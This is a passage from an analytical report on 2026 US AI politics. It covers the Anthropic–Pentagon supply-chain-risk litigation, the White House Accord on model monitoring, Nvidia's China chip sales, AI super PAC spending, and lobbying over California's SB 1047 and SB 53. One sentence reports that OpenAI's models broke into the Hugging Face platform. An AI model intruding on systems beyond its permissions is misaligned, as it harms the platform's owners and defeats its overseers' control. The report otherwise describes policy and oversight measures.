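| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the Department, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Department reasonably feared that Claude's restrictions would impede its work |
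| Practical effect | Strikes down this designation | Lets the Department bar Anthropic products from its own work and its contractors' work for it |

The two courts considered different ways Anthropic might interfere with the military's use of Claude. Judge Rita Lin in California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model after handing it over, and that its usage policy is only a contract term. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" during development. These descriptions can both be true, because Anthropic can't switch off a model the Pentagon already has but does decide how the next one behaves. The Pentagon's best protection is to test each new version before using it, which it already does.

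The judges also disagreed about motive. Lin attributed the government's conduct to its anger at Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals majority, accepted that Anthropic may have had noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" by a contractor is not the kind of risk the law covers, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

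Government lawyers had already narrowed Hegseth's announcement, telling the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. This mattered more to Anthropic than the contract did. A ban on all business with military contractors would have cut it off from many customers, while the $200 million, two-year contract averaged $100 million a year, about 0.1% of the $81 billion annual run rate it reported in October.

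### What the rival developers did

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge. In July OpenAI said in published principles that its military contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If those clauses bind the Department, it accepted restrictions from OpenAI close to those it had punished Anthropic for insisting on, which would support Lin's finding of retaliation. If the Department decides for itself what the clauses mean, OpenAI conceded the point that Anthropic would not.

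In court, by contrast, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, and four technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists one brief for the government, filed by Thayer. A rival could gain from the loss of Anthropic's contract, but any government supplier could be labelled next. Anthropic made the same point in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every contractor (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

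Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. That day, Samuel Morse predicted that it would, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two in the court record.

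### Control over releases

The federal government has no general power to approve or block the release of an AI model. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June, provides for testing by the National Security Agency (NSA), but companies take part voluntarily.

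Officials still have a good deal of informal influence. In April, less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and the NSA was soon reported to be using it. Michael called Mythos a separate national security matter that the whole government was handling. Both sides had reason to cooperate while they fought in court, because Anthropic needed the administration's goodwill and the administration wanted the model.

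A developer that wants contracts or export licences has a reason to delay a release if an official asks it to, and the measures against Anthropic showed that a company could be penalised for refusing the government. This makes it hard to tell how far the White House slowed releases in 2026, because a developer that holds a model back may be complying with a private request or may have found a problem itself, and its public announcement could be the same either way. A claim that the White House delayed a particular model therefore needs support from a document or an account from someone involved.

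### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and several others attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

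The one-page text asks each company to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. It does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, and the companies are to meet regularly to write the standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

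Nobody can enforce the Accord because no statute backs it and it sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". In theory a regulator could treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but a promise to set up a board committee would be an awkward basis for that case. The text leaves open the possibility that Congress will later write the same steps into law.

The Accord let the companies choose the approach that suited them best. They could design their own controls, with no deadline and no regulator. It still might have been better than no Accord, since the Republican Congress of the time had passed no law requiring outside audits of frontier models. Whether it was depends on which companies have since hired an evaluator, which the Accord does not require them to disclose.

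Officials and legislators with legal powers have since gone further. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair. Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits and wider incident reporting. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it would support mandatory annual audits, so at least one signatory was willing to go beyond the Accord. Signing the Accord did not help Anthropic with the Pentagon, as Michael's remarks seven weeks later show.

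### Nvidia's chips and China

Nvidia supplies frontier developers, but it depends on security policy more directly than they do. It wants to sell its AI chips in China, where the military might use them. Both sides of the dispute over these sales appeal to the AI race with China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that sales keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Opponents, including Amodei, reply that those developers' greatest shortage is of advanced chips.

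In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Trump also announced that the government would take a quarter of the revenue, which may also have influenced the decision. Licensing records show that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China.

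Lau and colleagues describe what happened next. In late October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. On 17 November the board said that it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to change their minds, and Huang was chief executive again by 23 November.

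The same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to the foreign companies on it. According to the Times, Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for suspected smuggling for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The timing is suspicious, but it does not show that the lawyers caused the transfer.

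Huang's return made Congress more hostile to Nvidia. The House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Senate Democrats promised to investigate why the president had intervened, and House Democrats began examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to the commerce secretary's family had influenced his decisions. In early December Huang was preparing to testify before both chambers.

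### What secrecy keeps from the public

Some findings about frontier risk go only to people with security clearances. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic to test whether Claude gives away dangerous nuclear knowledge, partly in a classified setting. Publishing the questions and answers would help the people the tests are meant to stop, so the public has to rely on the developer and the agency to say how serious the risk is. After Trump's February order the same agency issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. If they covered this testing, the government gave up evidence about a nuclear risk because of a dispute over contract terms.

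Military use also limits what the developer knows. The Defense Department and outside cloud companies test each Claude model before the military uses it. Anthropic does not supervise the tests and cannot see the military's prompts. If Claude made a serious mistake in an operation, the Department would know, but Anthropic and the public might not. In most disputes about AI policy, the developer knows more about its model's failures than officials do, but here officials could easily know more.

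Without the lawsuits, the public would probably not have seen Michael's memorandum or his emails with Amodei. The record still has gaps. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else.

Most arrangements made in 2026 give the public little new information. Results from the voluntary tests go to the NSA, an intelligence agency that classifies much of its work. Under the Accord, outside evaluators report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four steps requires a company to publish the report or send it to the government. Agencies could safely publish that a test took place, who ran it and whether the model crossed a threshold set beforehand, without revealing how it did so.

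### Who had the stronger hand

The Defense Department had more bargaining power over its own contracts. It had other suppliers, and OpenAI's quick deal made the threat to replace Anthropic credible. Anthropic did better outside that market, because most of its revenue came from other customers and it could go to court. Its record stock-market listing in November suggests that investors did not expect the label to ruin it. A smaller company that sold mainly to the government would have found it much harder to refuse the department's demands.

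The companies had the advantage on the Accord. Trump did not want binding rules, so they did not have to fight for voluntary ones. The China argument worked for the same reason, since the administration already disliked regulation and could cite it as a respectable justification. Neither side clearly prevailed on releases. Developers know first what a new model can do and choose when to announce it, while officials can create difficulties for a company that ignores them.

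Nvidia had more success with the president than Anthropic did, although a chip supplier that wants to sell in China might seem the greater security concern. This suggests that a company's relationship with the White House mattered at least as much as its importance to national security. Anthropic had publicly opposed the administration on AI rules and military use, while Huang had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. But influence based on a personal relationship with the president doesn't extend to Congress. Nvidia's influence over export policy was already weakening by December, when the company was looking for Democratic lobbyists.

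## What did lobbying and election money buy?

Nvidia's search for Democratic lobbyists was an ordinary response to a change of majority. Companies and their executives also spend money on elections, and US law makes them disclose much of what they spend on lobbying and elections. The public therefore knows more about this money than about private meetings or friendships with the president, but finding out what the money achieved is much harder.

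### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

In 2025, the last full year on file, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, and Google's parent company reported more than $10 million. OpenAI reported about $3 million, up from $1.76 million the year before, and Anthropic also reported about $3 million, up from $720,000. Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, antitrust and advertising, and the disclosure forms do not divide the money by subject, so nobody outside the companies knows how much went to AI lobbying. The forms also leave out most of what a company spends on advertising, think tanks and academic research.

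Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying the European Union, about a third more than two years earlier. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. The estimate relies on what companies declare in the EU's register, and most of the companies counted do not train frontier models.

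The same group found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, when the EU was negotiating the final text of its AI Act. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12 and academics had one. The companies still did not get everything they wanted, since the Act kept its duties for general-purpose models.

### The two election networks

Most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional races that reporters followed came from two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

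The super PAC network Leading the Future began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same amount. In April 2026, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the money raised at just over $75 million. The larger figure probably included pledges, which donors do not always keep.

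Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants stricter rules and opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that in February 2026 Anthropic itself announced a $20 million contribution to Public First Action, a related non-profit, on condition that the money not go to elections.

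The condition has limited effect because a non-profit that receives $20 million for general advocacy can use its other donations for elections. Anthropic could therefore still help pay for campaigns indirectly. Nobody outside can check whether this happened, because Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, though Carson has said that they include employees of OpenAI and Google (Rep. Lieu's office, reprinting a CNBC article). A group that wants AI companies to be more open should expect criticism for not disclosing its donors. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article.

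Both networks support some safeguards, including protections for children online, and they disagree most about whether federal law should override state law. Both depend largely on funding from people who make money from AI. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules, spent much less. News reports of its spending on three House races add up to roughly $2 million to $3 million.

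Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI, spent more than either network. He put more than $445 million into the elections, including about $205 million into the Texas Senate race, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. His candidate there lost. Trackers of AI money usually leave Musk out because he has many other reasons to spend on politics, but his spending would presumably give xAI access too. Counts of congressional spending also leave out Meta's own super PACs for state elections.

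### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's total for the two networks is $21.3 million, while Fortune (2026) reported $27 million, perhaps because it counted more groups. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

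Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores and he lost, but the race is a poor example of money deciding an election, because Bores had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". If he votes as he campaigned, his votes on AI will be much the same as Bores's would have been.

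The race also hurt Leading the Future. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is a bad outcome for a group that wants light rules. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again (NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report).

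Earlier races had suggested that this kind of spending could fail. In March the AI and cryptocurrency industries put millions into the Illinois Democratic primaries and often lost (Fortune, 2026). In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

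### The November results

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Bloomberg counted 41 of its 48 candidates elected to Congress, with two races still undecided. The Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith later lost one of those races, for a Mississippi Senate seat (CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026)), so the final number is 41 or 42, depending on the other race. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

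Leading the Future's worst defeat was in the South Carolina Senate race. It and Building the Future, a closely linked new super PAC, spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to support the Republican, Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who each wrote a state AI law. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". At least 85% of Leading the Future's candidates won, though, compared with 59% of Public First's. These win rates are weak evidence of influence unless safe seats are counted separately from competitive ones.

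### How to read a win rate

The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, was the model for the AI networks, and its 2026 record shows the problem clearly. A spokesman said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided the races by how close they were expected to be. (Molly White is a writer who runs Tech Influence Watch, a tracker of crypto and AI political money.) Her count differs slightly from Fairshake's:

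| | Races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Fairshake's favourites would have won nearly all of their races even if its money had no effect. If the 18 competitive races were coin tosses, it would have won about nine of them by luck. With the other 74 races, that makes 83 wins out of 92, or 90%. It won 84. Winning even 12 or 13 of the competitive races by chance would not have been very surprising. Fairshake got its high win rate by choosing races it could hardly lose, a strategy White calls "back the winners".

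The AI networks need the same treatment. White's earlier post-election article, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. Most of the money in that count came from crypto. The AI networks' own part in it, with three other contested races from news reports, looks like this:

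| Race | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and Building the Future | $4.1–4.8 million | Lost |
| Mississippi Senate | Leading the Future | Part of a $2 million campaign in several states | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
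| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future | Over $300,000, in the primaries | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First | $600,000 against the incumbent | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000, in the primary | Won |

Leading the Future won one of these five races. If all five are among Bloomberg's 48, it won at least 40 of the other 43, or 93%. The list is probably incomplete, and reporters are more likely to write about upsets than about narrow wins, so one in five may understate its success rate in races like these. But the pattern is the same as Fairshake's.

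The split also depends on the date of the ratings. Tech Influence Watch's *Elections* uses ratings from late October. Leading the Future announced its Senate campaign in September, when Mississippi and South Carolina looked like safe Republican states. It was probably trying to back winners there too, and the seats became competitive afterwards. Counting those losses as failed gambles overstates how much risk the network chose to take.

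Public First's lower win rate doesn't show that it spent less wisely. It put nearly a quarter of its money into the Bores primary, where the outcome was uncertain, and a group that spends on competitive races will lose some of them. One of its main beneficiaries, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, narrowly won her primary.

The losses, like the wins, are weak evidence of the money's effect. Democrats gained eight Senate seats in a year of high prices and an unpopular war with Iran, and a president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no particular interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its biggest races. Graham might have lost by the same margin without any involvement by AI companies.

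### What research finds about money and politics

Many political science studies have found that money has less influence than the public debate suggests. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed studies of whether contributions to members of Congress affected their votes. In about three quarters of cases, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite effect to the one donors wanted. Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, so a simple comparison of donations and votes exaggerates the money's effect.

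The evidence that money buys access is better, because some of it comes from an experiment. Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees would be local campaign donors, and told the others that they would be local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

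Money may also affect how hard legislators work on an issue. Hall and Wayman (1990) studied three House committees and found that interest group contributions were associated with more effort by sympathetic members while a bill was being drafted, but not with changed votes. This effort could matter a great deal for AI law, because a few members write most of the details and the rest have little time to learn them.

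Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact in general elections had an average effect of about zero on voters' choices, because most voters follow their party. Persuasion worked better in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. This fits Leading the Future's stated strategy. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the group concentrated on primaries because it thought that money there did more to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI policy.

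The AI networks have so far had mixed results from the politicians they supported. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI regulation, which the network's funders oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California received nearly $600,000 in support and has stressed preserving American innovation and competitiveness, which is close to the network's position. He may well have held this view already, in which case the support did not change his mind.

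Direct contributions to candidates also look more like payment for access than an attempt to change who sits in Congress. Tech Influence Watch lists $108,887 from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Both had safe seats, and giving them nearly the same amount makes more sense for donors who want meetings with whoever is in charge than for donors who care which party wins.

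*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to industry super PACs and non-profits that hide their donors. The Center argues that corporations tend to get the policies they "bought and paid for". I think the research supports a narrower claim. Money reliably gets donors a hearing, and it may get them more effort from legislators who already support them, but the evidence that it changes votes is weak.

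### Quiet politics and the retreat from contested races

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared disputes over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when few voters were paying attention, because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise. That advantage shrank when the public took a lasting interest, because politicians then had to consider voters' reactions. On this account, business has the most influence when it can keep a subject out of public attention, and large, visible campaign spending is a sign that quiet methods are not enough.

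Some of the AI spending seems intended to avoid drawing attention to AI. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas. The ad called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and did not mention AI except for a line about technology investment to defeat China (The Texas Tribune (2026)). Viewers would not have known that AI regulation was the reason for the ad. Gober won the nomination.

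Both networks then largely withdrew from contested races. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Few observers had expected this in July, when Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the network's $31 million reserve meant its biggest spending might lie ahead.

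Public attention is one explanation. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. By October, an ad that voters could trace to the AI industry might have hurt the candidate it was meant to help. That month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Other explanations fit the same facts. Leading the Future believes primaries are a better use of money, which would explain a pause after them even if it did not fear voters. Donors were also pulling out, but the network had more than $20 million left over, so it was not short of money. A group that wants allies in both parties also has a reason to avoid close races in a year like 2026, because spending against the next majority's candidates could offend that party. This last explanation seems underrated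 to me, though it would apply less to the late money for Graham, which was spent against a Democrat in a race that was becoming competitive.

The change between July and October is the best clue. The advantages of primaries were the same in both months, but public hostility had grown and a Democratic victory had become more likely. This supports Culpepper's account, though ordinary caution about which party would win could also explain the change. A private memo from one of the networks would be more conclusive than the spending records.

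Voters who paid attention to data centres may not follow the wording of safety rules, and the companies will still be lobbying when the new members start to read drafts.

### Blocking a law and passing one

Stopping a federal law is easier than passing one. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money often failed to get its way, largely because existing policy usually stayed in place regardless of spending. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made a similar point after the election, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will have at least 55 seats in January, so they will need several Republican votes for most bills. Forty-one senators can block a bill, so a network that helps a few dozen safe incumbents may get a good return on small sums.

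But the 60-vote rule also works against Leading the Future, because its main aim is a national law that overrides state laws, which would have to pass the Senate. If Congress does nothing, the states can keep writing their own AI laws, which the network was set up to prevent. The crypto industry, which helped elect dozens of sympathetic legislators in 2024, has had mixed results in Congress. Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on dollar-backed tokens, but in September 2026 the Senate voted against advancing the industry's larger bill, the Clarity Act, because of Democratic opposition (CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*).

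### Legislators who decide not to act

Election results cannot show whether a legislator dropped an idea for fear of a hostile ad campaign. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, argued that Leading the Future meant to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out" (quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). In a more general model by the economists Chamon and Kaplan (2013), an interest group can influence a politician by threatening to support the opponent. If the politician gives in, the group never has to spend the money, so contribution records understate its influence.

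This could be a cheap way to get influence. After the election, Leading the Future had enough money left for about two and a half campaigns the size of the one against Bores. It could not attack every member of Congress who sponsors an AI safety bill, but no member knows beforehand who the targets will be. Large announcements, such as the claim of $140 million, help make the threat believable even if some of the money never arrives.

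Several things weakened the threat of attacks from Leading the Future in 2026. Public First spent more than Leading the Future, so a legislator who supported strict rules could expect help as well as attacks. Wiener and Rutinel won seats in Congress after writing the kind of law that Leading the Future opposes. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members will be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. He may be right about members who face a competitive general election in 2028, but members in safe seats have more to fear from a primary, where turnout is low and ads have more effect.

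Public First is less likely to help a legislator who proposes a tax on computing, because the tax would cost some of its donors money. The people who defied the networks are also easy to find because they ran for office and gave interviews, while news reports about the midterms will not mention someone who quietly decided not to introduce a bill.

A researcher could still look for deterrence in the legislative record by comparing how many AI safety bills members sponsored before and after Leading the Future began in August 2025. The comparison should separate retiring members, who have no campaign to protect, from those facing a primary. If sponsorship fell only among members running again, that would be better evidence of deterrence than any win rate.

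## How far have companies changed the text of AI laws?

Anyone can compare a bill's published drafts with the companies' letters and the final law, which isn't possible for an idea that a legislator quietly drops. This comparison is better for finding changes than for explaining them, because conversations with a governor stay private.

### Two states, four texts

The legislatures of California and New York each passed a strong bill on frontier risk, but both states ended up with a weaker law. Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed Wiener's SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislative leaders had agreed to amendments that replaced much of its text.

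| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million in training costs | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million in training costs | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
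| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In both states, the final law dropped the ban on releasing a dangerous model and reduced the fines, but kept the duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents.

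### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down models under their control. The state attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it wasn't certain.

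Anthropic, the developer friendliest to regulation, also had the most visible effect on the bill's text, and that effect was to weaken it. In July 2024 it asked lawmakers to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. In August they did both, and also removed a penalty for perjury, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Wiener said the amendments answered concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry. Evidence of influence is rarely stronger than a written request, a matching amendment and the sponsor's own account.

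Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as its opponents wanted. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a developer's system was used in high-risk settings. These arguments are reasonable, but they can't fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which also reserves its main duties for the biggest developers and ignores where people use a model.

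Economic worries fit the two decisions better. OpenAI had argued that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to the law firm Linklaters, and The Japan Times (2024) reported industry warnings that the bill could drive AI companies out of the state. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, later said that Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to how an overly strict law would affect their states' AI economies (Politico, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, 2026). If he is right, the veto is a better example of structural power than any of the disputes over data centres.

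Some academics also opposed SB 1047, and eight Democratic members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it, according to the Bloomberg Government commentary *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*. Nobody knows whether he would have signed the bill if the companies had not objected.

### SB 53, a compromise

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to advise on new rules. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which make up most of SB 53. Under the law, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft.

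Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it a step in the right direction after it passed. OpenAI lobbied against it, writing to Newsom in August 2025: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This argument was weak because the bill's main duties did not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

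OpenAI also asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had joined comparable federal or European schemes. The final law includes a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. Lawmakers also deleted a requirement in a July draft that large developers hire outside auditors from 2030. The experts' report was favourable to third-party assessment, so it does not explain the deletion. It is unclear who asked for it.

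Politico concluded that, after substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists, California and New York had passed rules that "largely reflect the company's preferred policies." Although OpenAI opposed SB 53, Lehane's account suggests that a law of this kind was its second choice. He said these states were always going to regulate, and the only question was what kind of rules they would write. OpenAI wanted a federal law that overrode the states. Without one, it could accept a disclosure law that added little legal liability.

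Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions. Lehane has a professional reason to claim credit, and Newsom has an obvious reason to deny that a company shaped his decisions. I think the experts' advice and Newsom's wish to keep the industry in California explain most of SB 53, while company pressure probably explains some of what was missing from it.

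OpenAI has since changed its position. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it asked California to make the law stricter by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing. The next month Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*), without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it. Whether a stricter law would also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals is a separate question.

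### The subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group that supported the bill. At least seven non-profit groups critical of OpenAI received subpoenas in connection with Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, so some questions about its funding were to be expected. But Calvin said the subpoena also demanded his private communications about SB 53, which have much less to do with the lawsuit.

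The subpoenas had no visible effect on the law. The legislature passed SB 53 in September, Newsom signed it, and Calvin went public in October. They could have a larger effect on advocacy, because answering a subpoena is a minor expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a group with a few employees. Calvin kept criticising the company, but the prospect of a subpoena may deter others.

### New York's RAISE Act

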